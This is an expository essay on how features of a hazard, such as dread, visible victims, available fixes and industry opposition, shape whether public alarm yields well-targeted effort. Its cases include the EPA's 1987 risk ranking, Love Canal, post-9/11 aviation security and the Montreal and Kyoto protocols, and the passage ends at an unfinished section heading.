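# Which features of a hazard decide whether public attention produces useful effort

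## Salience, effort and what makes effort useful

When a hazard suddenly becomes news, governments and companies tend to respond with money, research and law. The response sometimes reduces the danger, but sometimes it goes to the wrong part of the problem or stops before it has achieved anything. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied this pattern for decades, in cases including pollution, epidemics, terrorism and nuclear power. The question of whether public attention will produce useful effort now also arises for catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions.

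Similar levels of alarm have had very different results. The standard comparison is between depletion of the ozone layer and climate change. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) notes that people widely believed these to be the world's two largest environmental problems, and that they have much the same structure: many countries cause the damage, future generations stand to suffer most of it, and the present generation has to pay. He sets out to explain why the United States nevertheless adopted the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, with relative ease but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate. The Montreal Protocol phased out production of the substances that destroy ozone, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*.

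Public alarm can also lead to effort that saves few lives for the money spent. When train crashes worried the British public, the railways spent about £585 million on equipment that makes a collision less likely after a train runs a red light. *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* puts the cost at between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved, at a time when Britain officially valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million. About six passengers a year were dying in rail accidents, but survey respondents guessed 99 on average. About 3,500 people a year were dying on the roads, and there are indications that the same money could have saved perhaps ten times as many lives there.

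### Amount, direction and duration

Salience is the amount of attention that the public, the press and officials give a hazard at a given time. Effort is the money, staff, research, laws and enforcement that people then direct at the hazard. A surge is a rapid rise in effort after a hazard becomes salient. Judging a surge requires knowing where the effort went and how long it lasted, as well as how large it was. Targeting is the extent to which effort goes to the parts of a hazard where it can prevent the most harm. Useful effort is well targeted and lasts long enough to reduce expected harm, which is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

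In an invented example, an industrial solvent seeps into wells, with an expected harm of 90 units a year, and the lorries that carry it occasionally explode, with an expected harm of 10 units a year. Every $100 million spent on either problem removes 10% of that problem's original yearly harm. A lorry then explodes on live television, and the government finds $300 million. Spending it all on wells averts 30% of 90, or 27 units a year, while spending it all on lorries averts 30% of 10, or 3 units. The same salience and the same surge in funding can therefore produce results that differ by a factor of nine. If the government spends $200 million on lorries and $100 million on wells, it averts 2 + 9 = 11 units, or about 41% of what it could have averted.

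The length of funding also matters. If protection lasts only as long as the funding, one year of spending on wells ($300 million) averts as much harm as nine years of spending on lorries ($2.7 billion). But if the well filters take three years to build and the money stops after one, the spending on wells averts no harm.

The smaller pathway can still be the better target. If cleaning up wells cost ten times as much, $100 million would avert 0.9 units if spent on wells and 1 unit if spent on the lorries. The government that chose the lorries because of the television pictures would then have made the better choice by luck.

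### The 1987 ranking

The harm done by real hazards is not known in advance, so judging whether effort is well targeted requires an estimate of where the harm lies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to produce one for its whole field in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (2001) describes this as the first effort by a federal agency to explicitly compare a set of environmental risks.

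About 75 EPA managers and experts spent about nine months dividing the field into 31 environmental problems and ranking them by the risk that remained under existing controls. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials, and did not combine the four rankings. Morgenstern, who then headed the office that published the ranking, acknowledges in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that it represents expert opinion more than measurement. For hazardous air pollutants, for example, the staff had reasonable data on about 30 chemicals and little or nothing on hundreds or even thousands of others. They had to guess whether the 30 were the most dangerous of these chemicals or only a small part of the problem.

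Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its ranking with polls that the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. The table lists the problems on which his article in EPA Journal (1987) says experts and the public differed most, with the level of effort that Morgenstern thought EPA was giving each.

| Problem | Public concern (place among 15 risks) | Expert ranking | EPA effort |
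|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | High (1st) | Medium or low | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3rd) | Medium or low | Low |
| Chemicals at work | Medium (6th) | High for health | Low |
| Pesticides on food | Medium (7th) | High or medium overall | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10th) | High for health | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low (11th) | High for health | Low |
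| Global warming | Low (15th) | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low |

The gap is clearest for hazardous waste. In the Roper polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, 36% knew of a toxic waste problem in their own community, and 16% thought any such waste was near enough to threaten their own health. The task force knew how strongly people felt and double-checked its ranking, but kept it because few people lived close to waste sites, even though the sites posed a very serious risk in certain places. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses, is the reverse case. Peter Sandman, a professor of environmental journalism at Rutgers University, wrote in the same issue of EPA Journal that radon almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the abandoned waste sites in the federal Superfund clean-up programme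 combined. Millions of people who worried about toxic waste had chosen not to test their homes for radon.

Similar gaps appear outside pollution. In a study that Flynn describes, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 risk assessors ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the assessors ranked them 7th.

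Allen and Morgenstern agree that EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates. But a match between one set of polls and one agency's programmes cannot show what caused what. Congress set most of EPA's agenda by statute, so the public's worries may have reached the budget through legislators. Chemical accidents were an exception to the match, since they ranked third on the public's list and EPA was doing little about them. The two officials also disagree about how dangerous such accidents were. Allen lists them as a medium or low risk, while Morgenstern counts them among the high risks that EPA was neglecting.

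A gap between risk and effort also does not prove that the effort was badly aimed. Morgenstern points out that some risks looked low because EPA had worked hard on them. His example is water pollution from industry and cities, which might well have returned if the agency had stopped. He adds that this does not explain hazardous waste, where the risks looked low even without much past effort. The more serious problem is that the task force never asked how much each risk could be reduced, or at what cost. In the solvent example, taking these into account reversed the answer. Leaving them out kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the staff who took part, because a ranking of risks alone could not directly determine anyone's budget.

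Morgenstern still suspected that money should move towards the neglected high risks. He reasoned that the first steps in any programme usually remove the most harm for the money. This seems sensible, but he acknowledged that he had no analysis to support it.

EPA's head later asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the exercise, and the board gave the job to a committee of 39 scientists and other experts. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), put American spending on environmental protection at about $100 billion a year, so even a small mistake in setting priorities was expensive. Their first recommendation, quoted by Ann Bostrom in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), was that EPA should target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". On paper, this corrects the flaw in the 1987 exercise, because an opportunity depends on what a remedy can do as well as on the size of the risk.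 The 1987 ranking did not immediately shift resources at EPA, according to Konisky, but all ten of the agency's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities later made their own rankings.

### Whose ranking should count

All of this treats the experts' list as the standard, and many people think it is the wrong one. The task force deliberately left out whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily, whether it was familiar, and whether it was distributed fairly. Lee Thomas, the EPA administrator who commissioned the ranking, acknowledged in an interview with EPA Journal that the public gives these factors great weight. Konisky says a narrowly technical ranking may also miss beauty and fairness between generations.

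Sandman built the point into his definition of risk as the sum of "hazard", meaning the death rate, and "outrage", meaning everything else that angers people. In one of his examples, hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people some time in the next decade. Each kills 50 people a year in expectation, but Sandman thought that people would probably accept A and certainly refuse B. Milton Russell, an economist who had run policy and planning at EPA, argued alongside him in EPA Journal that citizens might knowingly choose to be poorer and sicker than the experts' plan would leave them, and that American government gives them the right to do so. He added the condition that they first learn what the experts estimate and what the alternatives would cost.

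Experts' risk estimates also depend on their values. Bostrom shows that two experts with identical data will rank risks differently if one looks at the worst possible outcome and the other at the average loss, or if one counts only cancers and the other also counts lost fertility. She cites a survey in which university scientists saw greater risk in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists working as business consultants did. The choice between worst case and average matters a great deal for any hazard that is unlikely but would do enormous harm.

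The strongest reply on the experts' side is about fairness. In *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* (1997), Cross argues that people dread unfamiliar people as easily as unfamiliar technology, and that a government which follows public pressure will mostly serve those who are good at applying it. He reports that better-off communities tended to have more Superfund sites marked for clean-up. When regulators replaced DDT, a persistent pesticide, with chemicals that break down faster but are more acutely poisonous, wildlife and the general public benefited, but deaths among farmworkers rose sharply. Cross writes as an advocate and takes his cases from other people's research. Still, the cases weaken the assumption that public concern can stand in for consent and fairness, and they give anyone concerned with fairness a reason to measure it directly.

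Wolff is more patient with the public. He argues that people have to say what a safety policy was for before calling it irrational, and that reducing fear is a possible aim. He reluctantly adds that calming people with nearly useless safety devices might even be cheaper than educating them out of their fears.

The argument mixes two questions. One is whether a society was entitled to spend its money as it did, which depends on consent, fairness and peace of mind, among other things, and experts in toxicology have no special authority over those. The other is whether the spending made people safer, which depends on expected harm. Experts' estimates of that harm are a better starting point than polls, even though the data are often poor, because most people have never seen the evidence on most hazards. A country may reasonably pay extra, for the sake of fairness, to clean up a dump whose neighbours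 never agreed to it, but that spending does nothing to reduce the harm from radon.

### Six features and four explanations

Six features of a hazard might decide whether a surge of public attention produces useful effort. Dread, as psychologists measure it in studies of risk perception, is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. A visible victim is a named person known to have been harmed by the hazard. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among experts, who may agree that a hazard exists and still dispute its cause, size or remedy. An available fix is an effective remedy that exists or is close to existing, and that someone can buy or require at a known cost. Industry opposition is resistance from companies that would have to pay for the remedy or give up a product. An activist constituency is an organised group that keeps pressing for action after general attention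 has faded.

The rival explanations emphasise different factors. According to the first, fear decides, so dread and visible victims determine how large a surge is and where it goes. According to the economic explanation, governments act when they expect a remedy to bring them more than it costs, which is roughly how Sunstein explains the American choice between the ozone and climate treaties. The political explanation emphasises organised interests, with patients and activists sustaining effort and industry blocking or diverting it. According to the fourth, the hazard itself matters less than the agencies, laws and expert bodies that already exist when the alarm comes.

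## The case for fear and visible victims as the deciding features

The psychologist Paul Slovic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and the economists Timur Kuran and Richard Zeckhauser have each developed part of the argument that fear decides which hazards get action. The combined argument is that people judge a hazard mostly by how it feels, which has little to do with how many people it kills. Once frightened, they think about the worst outcome and hardly at all about its probability. Fear also spreads through news and conversation, so a single vivid event can alarm a whole country within weeks. Politicians get credit for acting and blame for doing nothing, so they direct money and laws at whatever frightens voters most. A hazard that nobody dreads, and whose victims nobody can picture, gets very little, even if it kills far more people.

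Much of the evidence for this comes from questionnaires and small experiments, and some parts of it have held up much better than others.

### How psychologists measure dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate the risks of everyday life. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, with almost the same questions, on 75 Americans they recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable*, 2016).

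Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including food colouring, skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Some ranked them by the risk of death and others by the benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 50 meant five times as much risk or benefit as a 10. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity or technology would have to be. Finally, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, which covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill and care can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

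Averaging over the participants gives a table of 30 hazards, each with nine average ratings, and many of the ratings overlap. Hazards rated high for gut dread also tended to be rated high for being fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match) and for killing many people at once (0.68). Factor analysis replaces the nine ratings with a few weighted averages, called factors, that keep as much of the variation between hazards as possible. Two factors were enough here, because they accounted for 84% of the variation and a third would have added only 6%. One factor, called unknown risk or unfamiliarity, combines newness, delay and poor understanding. The other is dread, which in 2013 combined the gut reaction with lack of control, mass death, involuntary exposure and fatal outcomes. Nuclear power had the highest rating for gut dread, 5.28 out of 7, while motor vehicles got 2.56.

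The number of factors needed depends on what people rate. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 possible threats to the natural environment on 30 scales, and needed five factors to describe the ratings.

Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risks reduced and the more strictly they want government to regulate it. The hazard's unfamiliarity had less influence on these preferences.

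If that is right, it matters whether people dread the hazards that kill the most. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested this using ratings of 84 hazards that Slovic and his colleagues had collected from 175 people. They examined which qualities of a hazard predicted its average ratings for risk and dread, including the number of deaths respondents expected in a normal year. The more deaths people expected from a hazard, the riskier they rated it, with a coefficient of 0.37, where 0 would mean no relationship after allowing for the other qualities. For dread the coefficient was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. So people did not dread a hazard more because they thought it killed many others. They dreaded hazards more if they threatened future generations or could kill many people at once, and less if they enjoyed them. The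 result depends partly on how the answers were coded. When Gregory and Mendelsohn recoded them into three coarse grades, expected deaths did predict dread, although still much more weakly than they predicted perceived risk (0.23 against 0.62).

The 2013 replication supports the map but casts doubt on its connection to demand for government action. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years. In 1978, the items rated riskiest tended to be the ones people most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 those correlations had dropped to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score but on average were content to leave that risk roughly where it was. They wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer, but nuclear power less than three times safer. These answers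 bear on the demand for law because participants had been told that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation.

These answers are limited evidence because they come from 75 people who each spent about 90 minutes on a tiring task. The participants also wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, which suggests that the question puzzled them. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the risks really had fallen since 1978. Still, the first link in the argument is well established only for feelings. People in 2013 dreaded much the same things as people in 1978, but it is less clear that people calmly filling in a questionnaire want the government to act on their dread.

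### Neglecting the odds

Sunstein and Zeckhauser would reply that people are not calm when laws get made. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that under strong emotion people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this by asking people what they would pay to get out of an imaginary experiment. Some faced a risk of losing $20, and others a risk of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report the median answers in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. People facing the loss would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. People facing the shock would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Making the bad outcome 99 times as likely therefore multiplied the payment to avoid the loss by 18, but the payment to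 avoid the shock by less than one and a half.

Sandman, who defined risk as hazard plus outrage, and his colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste and radon. People reacted to nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but their reactions to radon depended on which it was. Switching from radon to nuclear waste changed reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein tested how much Harvard law students would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average offer rose from $59 to $241 when the risk was ten times as high. With a gruesome description of the cancer, it rose only from $212 to $250. The test included only 67 students, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the amounts.

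These experiments show people at their least careful, since nobody in the shock experiment had to pay. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often affect what people do, and that people consider the odds more when they can see what they must give up for a precaution. In one study he cites, frequent travellers would accept less expense and waiting time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster. But voters rarely face such a direct trade-off. Someone who demands tighter security after an attack does not get a bill for it, and the pressure on the government may be about the same whether another attack is likely or unlikely.

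Neglect of probability can also lead to indifference. Sunstein notes that people sometimes treat a risk as if it did not exist, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial. A theory that predicts both panic and indifference needs a way to predict which will occur, and in Sunstein's work with Kuran that depends largely on what other people are talking about.

### How alarm feeds on itself

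*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Reports of a danger make examples easier to recall, so people become more worried, talk about it more and prompt more reports. This continues because people who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence of it, while others who have doubts keep quiet because doubting looks heartless or disloyal. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an "availability cascade", and they call people who deliberately start one "availability entrepreneurs".

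The main example for this view is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built on and around the site. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began to report children with burns and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA said these posed no threat, but a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories in June 1978 and started going door to door.

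In early August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed to move 25 pregnant women and children under two. Other residents wanted to know why their health mattered less. The governor was fighting a close election, and within weeks he agreed to move 239 families. Two studies that reported miscarriages, nervous breakdowns and damaged chromosomes got wide coverage, and anyone who questioned the data risked fierce criticism. Other scientists later discredited both studies. In May 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. Allocations had reached $13.6 billion by 1994. By the time Kuran and Sunstein first published the article, follow-up studies of the residents had found no abnormal pattern of illness.

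This partly explains why hazardous waste worried the public so much more than it worried the EPA's experts in 1987. Residents gave no weight to the health department's reassuring figures, and every attempt to calm them kept the subject in the news. A cascade also explains how quickly events moved. Gibbs took about two months to get from a newspaper story to a state of emergency, and Superfund was law within two and a half years.

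It is harder to say how much the cascade created from nothing. The EPA was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before the publicity began in 1978, so the alarm may mainly have brought the law sooner and with more money. Kuran and Sunstein also chose Love Canal as an example of error, and they admit in a footnote that opening with such a vivid story exploits the mental shortcut they describe. But they also say plainly that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that cascades helped.

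### One child or many

Gibbs's campaign included sick children and a neighbour who wept on national television. A well-known experiment supports the belief that such people move the public more than any statistic does. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) gave 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for filling in a survey, then a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Half the letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and the others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. Those who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the facts gave $1.17.

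Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Of these, the people who read about the girl gave $1.36 and those who read the facts gave $1.26, hardly more than without the lesson. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two appeals mainly by reducing what people gave to the girl. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to redirect public sympathy towards larger problems.

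The sympathy explanation had weak support from the start. Participants rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about the girl and those who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among those who read about the girl without the lesson, which Small and colleagues offer as a hint that emotion affected giving.

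Later research has also weakened the case for the main result. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, a meta-analysis of 41 experimental results, found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. Squaring that figure shows that identification accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. The effect was clearer when the victim was a single child in poverty shown in a photograph, which is close to what the original experiment used.

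FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a public atlas of replications, lists one direct replication, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and records it as a failure, although it should have had a good chance of working. In the original experiment, whether people were told about the girl or given the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. Maier and colleagues estimated that share at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3%. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans online and found that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one.

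So the evidence supports at most a small effect, perhaps confined to certain kinds of appeal. The public did send more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. But people remember such cases because they are unusual, and nobody keeps a record of the named children who received nothing.

Visible victims could still affect politics by helping a problem reach more people. A named child gives an editor a story and a campaigner something to show a legislator. The donation experiments cannot test this effect, because every participant gets a letter to read, whatever it contains. The effect may well be real, but the laboratory evidence that people usually cite for it is weak evidence for a different claim, that people give more after reading about an identifiable victim.

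### After September 11

If fear decides whether public attention produces useful effort, the attacks of 11 September 2001 should be the clearest case. They were sudden, deliberate and broadcast live, and newspapers printed photographs of the nearly 3,000 people killed. As this view predicts, Congress created a new federal agency for transport security within ten weeks.

Much of what followed also looks like probability neglect. In October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to a handful of addresses, and a few people died. The chance of infection was tiny for almost everyone, but the government spent heavily on protection and employers told staff how to open letters. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that spending on airport screening was out of proportion to the risk it removed, since screeners routinely failed to find weapons in numerous tests. They add that long security queues may push some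 travellers onto the roads, where they are much more likely to die. They acknowledge that hindsight can mislead, since the country may have been lucky that there was no larger anthrax plot, and they rest their case on the pattern across dozens of scares. Like Wolff, they count reassurance as a benefit.

The American reaction to terrorism cannot by itself show that fear made the difference, because the threat of further attacks was real. Sunstein (2007) therefore compares it with the reaction to climate change in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*. He observes that the United States reacted aggressively to terrorism and did very little about climate change, and that the Iraq War alone cost the country more than it expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost.

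Sunstein's explanation begins with how Americans informally weighed costs and benefits. They believed that strong action against terrorism would make them safer soon at a bearable cost, but did not believe this about action on climate change. Psychology shaped those beliefs. Everyone could picture another September 11, while few could picture a victim of a warmer climate. Terrorism also gave people someone to be angry at. The damage from climate change lay mostly in the future, which people discount too steeply. Sunstein concluded that Americans would support serious climate policy only if it seemed cheap, or if new information, such as a dramatic incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

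This is more persuasive than a theory of fear alone, but it concedes a good deal to the economic explanation. If people weigh expected benefits against price, even badly, a cheap remedy can produce action without much fear. The comparison also has only two cases, which differ in many ways besides dread. For example, terrorism had no domestic industry defending it. The comparison does show that, of two dangers that both threatened catastrophe, the more frightening one got much more effort in the same country in the same years.

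Dread and vivid events seem to make a large, fast response much more likely, but they do not guarantee one. The EPA, for example, had done little about chemical plant accidents despite the public's worry.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The September 11 attacks did little to show where the money should go. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call the Iraq War arguably the most severe recent overreaction to a threat, and they attribute it partly to public fear. Yet none of the 19 hijackers was Iraqi. Fear made voters willing to support drastic action, and officials chose which action to take.

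Aviation security allows a closer comparison, because the law that created the new agency in November 2001 also covered two different defences. One was a stronger, locked cockpit door, which stops hijackers from reaching the controls and flying the aircraft into a building. The other was a large expansion of the air marshals, armed officers in ordinary clothes who travel on a small share of flights.

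In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and air marshals about $180 million. The doors cost about $40 million a year and the marshals about $900 million. American regulators were usually willing to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life, so the doors cost less than the bottom of that range and the marshals cost 18 times the top.

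Nobody can observe the attacks that a door or a marshal prevents, so these figures depend on judgement. Dividing the costs by the results gives the assumed benefit, about 50 lives saved a year for the doors and five for the marshals. A defender of the marshals could reasonably call five too low, but to come within the $10 million limit they would have to save 90 lives a year, equivalent to preventing one attack on the scale of September 11 about every 33 years. That is less plausible than it sounds, because the marshals get credit only for attacks that would have succeeded despite the doors already in place and passengers who, knowing what hijackers may intend, are likely to fight back. The exact ratio of 225 to 1 is very uncertain, but the marshals' benefit would have to be underestimated by a very large factor for them to be the better buy.

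Both defences were responses to the same alarm, in the same year and through the same law. The dread, the victims and the television pictures were the same for both, so they cannot explain why one was much better value than the other. They do help explain why Congress acted within weeks and why money was available for both. The difference in value came from what each measure could physically do and what it cost, which a frightened public had little reason to examine.

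## The case for costs and available fixes

According to the economic explanation, useful effort generally depends on having a cheap remedy that works, such as hardened cockpit doors. Fear may put a hazard on the political agenda, but a government facing a huge bill for a doubtful benefit will usually avoid acting, however worried its voters are. An effective remedy is not enough, because it can be worth the cost to the world as a whole but not to the country or company that has to pay.

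### Montreal and Kyoto as bargains

The best-known argument for this view is Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Sunstein thinks the United States joined Montreal and rejected Kyoto mainly because of what its leaders expected each treaty to cost Americans and do for them. His figures for Montreal are EPA estimates from the time, and those for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

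| US costs and benefits, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with the treaty in force | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, if the US cut CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with the treaty in force | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, if the US cut emissions alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the two sets of figures differ by far too much for that to matter.

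The Montreal Protocol's benefits came mostly from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if the world halved CFC use. Most of those people had not been born, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on how much an analyst discounts future benefits, and the EPA used a relatively low discount rate. The agency may also have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if its estimate of the benefits was 170 times too high, the United States would still have broken even.

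The figures also help explain why the United States, which had good reason to act alone, pushed so hard for a treaty. If only the United States cut its CFCs, the ozone layer would lose 10.4% by 2050, compared with 15.7% if nobody did. By 2100, American cuts alone would hardly matter because other countries would be producing so much. The loss would be 49% instead of 50%, compared with 1.2% under the treaty.

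Kyoto required the United States to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level and set no limits for China or India. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Their estimate of the American cost ranged from $91 billion, if companies could buy emission permits anywhere in the world, to $852 billion, if they could not buy any. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the expected benefit. They also estimated that the treaty's costs to the world as a whole would exceed its benefits by $119 billion to $242 billion, so part of the trouble was that the treaty was a weak remedy.

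Sunstein claims only that American politicians in both parties had a rough sense of these numbers, and he does not vouch for their accuracy. In 1997, before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

The same reasoning explains why other governments changed sides between the two treaties. Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which the British company Imperial Chemical Industries exported in large quantities, but supported Kyoto. By 1997 British emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. German emissions had fallen 10% after East German industry collapsed, and the treaty required the European Union to cut its emissions by 8%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and since its emissions had fallen by 30%, it would have permits to sell. The United States faced the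 largest real cut. It also expected less damage than Europe. In estimates that Sunstein uses, 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States 0.45% of national income and western Europe 2.83%.

Sunstein admits that it is hard to draw general conclusions from only two treaties. But the comparison also provides evidence from each government, because we can compare how it responded to one treaty with how it responded to the other. A theory that some countries simply care more about the environment cannot explain why Britain and the United States swapped positions between the two treaties.

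### Why DuPont changed its position

The American chemical company DuPont made more than half of the country's CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it paid for a public relations campaign to defend them, but by 1986 it was calling for international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change in terms of the company's profits.

American consumers began to avoid spray cans containing CFCs in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 the EPA banned most of them. As a result, American producers lost roughly a fifth of the world market and had more factories than they needed. DuPont could not raise its prices in real terms for more than a decade. Its chemists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the others were expensive. The company stopped paying for the research around 1981, when further regulation began to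 look unlikely.

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while the old gases were on sale. But if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, customers would have no choice, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make the substitutes. A limit on CFCs would therefore make the substitutes profitable.

Customers put up little resistance to the higher price, because the gas was a small part of the products they sold. In an invented example, a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of gas, so a tenfold rise in the gas price makes the refrigerator cost $18 more, an increase of less than 4%. Manufacturers mainly wanted enough time to keep their existing equipment in use.

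DuPont also had reason to fear inaction, because its managers thought Congress or the EPA would eventually impose strict rules at home while European competitors carried on as before. They preferred a treaty that applied to everyone, though they would have liked a slower transition. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, it said it was following new scientific evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think the evidence brought forward a decision the company had largely made in 1986.

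The bet only partly paid off. Instead of waiting for a new chemical, electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs, then restricted some substitutes that also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. DuPont therefore did not control the outcome, but it no longer had a reason to block action on CFCs. Legal Planet adds that CFC makers sold many other chemicals, while many large energy companies earn almost all their money from fossil fuels, which helps explain their long campaign against climate policy.

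### Trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol was a much worse deal for developing countries. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and few households in poor countries owned a refrigerator yet. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90% of the world's CFCs. If developing countries stayed out of the treaty, factories could move there and undo much of its benefit.

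The negotiators used both pressure and money to get countries to join the treaty. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to ban imports of anything non-members had made using CFCs. Each new member made staying out more expensive, because a refrigerator factory in a non-member country lost another market. Developing countries that joined could increase their use of CFCs, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it.

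Richer countries set up the Multilateral Fund to help developing ones comply with the treaty. Its budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and $510 million for the next three years. By 2025 countries had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its own *Pioneering environmental change*. Pledges averaged about $150 million a year, which is very little for a worldwide change in an industry. The treaty has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

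The fund has also lasted long after the public stopped worrying about ozone. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, up from $540 million for the previous three years. But the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that about $429 million of this was money due from the earlier period and other sources. New contributions come to about $526 million. IISD reports that governments are due to negotiate the next three-year budget in November 2026.

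The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade penalties, and Montreal's would be hard to copy. Almost every traded product requires some fossil fuel to make, so restricting trade with non-members would mean restricting nearly all trade with them.

### Did cost-benefit analysis drive the decisions?

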